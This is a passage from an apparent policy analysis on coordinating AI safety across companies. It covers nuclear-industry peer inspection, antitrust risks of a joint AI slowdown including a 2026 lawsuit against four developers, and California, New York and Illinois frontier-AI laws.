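After the accident at Three Mile Island, American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experienced staff from other companies to inspect each plant and grade how well it is run. The industry's mutual insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums. Thomas notes that the operators created the institute only after direct regulation and insurance had failed to prevent the accident, and that a government regulator also watches the plants closely.

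No formula defines a well-run nuclear plant, so inspectors must use judgement. The standard can still influence behaviour because qualified people apply it, they give graded ratings, and a poor rating costs money. AI companies could copy these features, but they would find it harder to let rivals inspect their work. Nuclear operators usually sell electricity in different regions, so they lose little by sharing what they know, whereas an engineer from one AI company could learn another's most valuable secrets during an inspection.

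### When cooperation may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, an American antitrust law, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Felstead explains that courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but treat some kinds of agreement, such as price fixing, as illegal in themselves. A joint pause in AI development could look like an agreement to restrict output, which is one of the things the law was meant to stop.

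A contract that binds only if others sign best protects a cautious developer from its rivals, but it may carry more legal risk than slowing down alone. The contract is clearly an agreement, whereas a company that slows down entirely on its own hasn't made one.

Six days after the leaders of four AI companies endorsed a slower pace of AI development in September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026), the subscribers alleged that the leaders' public statements amounted to an unlawful agreement. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

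Felstead, writing before the lawsuit, suggested several ways to reduce the risk. Congress could amend an existing law that ensures courts weigh the merits of joint research instead of condemning it outright. The law excludes agreements that restrict output, but an amendment could allow temporary pauses in response to specific dangers. Regulators could also replace the guidelines on cooperation between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance.

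An antitrust exemption for specific dangers would need to define them, so an unclear threshold would make the legal protection unclear too. Thomas proposes a compulsory body under which developers could coordinate without antitrust liability, because Congress would have authorised it.

### What state laws require

Three American states have passed laws that make some contributions compulsory. The table draws on The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

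| State | Takes effect | Main duties of large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York (RAISE Act) | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois (SB 315) | January 2027 | Undergo independent audits every year, starting in 2028 |

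The reporting deadlines are exact, and a developer can't meet them by relying on its rivals. Companies write their own frameworks, however. Anterola and colleagues point out that California penalises a developer for breaking its own framework but not for falling below a shared minimum, and that no existing law enforces such a minimum across companies.

Holding developers to their own frameworks can discourage ambitious promises. A developer that promises 3,000 hours of outside testing and completes 2,500 has broken its framework, while one that promises and completes 1,000 has kept it. Promising "robust" testing is safer still, because it sets no specific target. In November 2026, WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* advised companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments, and to check them against their legal obligations and what they tell Congress and regulators. A company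 that followed this advice might improve its testing to match its promises, or it might weaken the promises.

A common legal minimum would remove the advantage of promising less. It would also ease competitive pressure, since no company selling in the same market could legally win customers by skipping the safety work. But a national rule would not cover all of the danger. As Kahn notes, a foreign government could build a powerful model for its own military and never offer it for sale in the United States.
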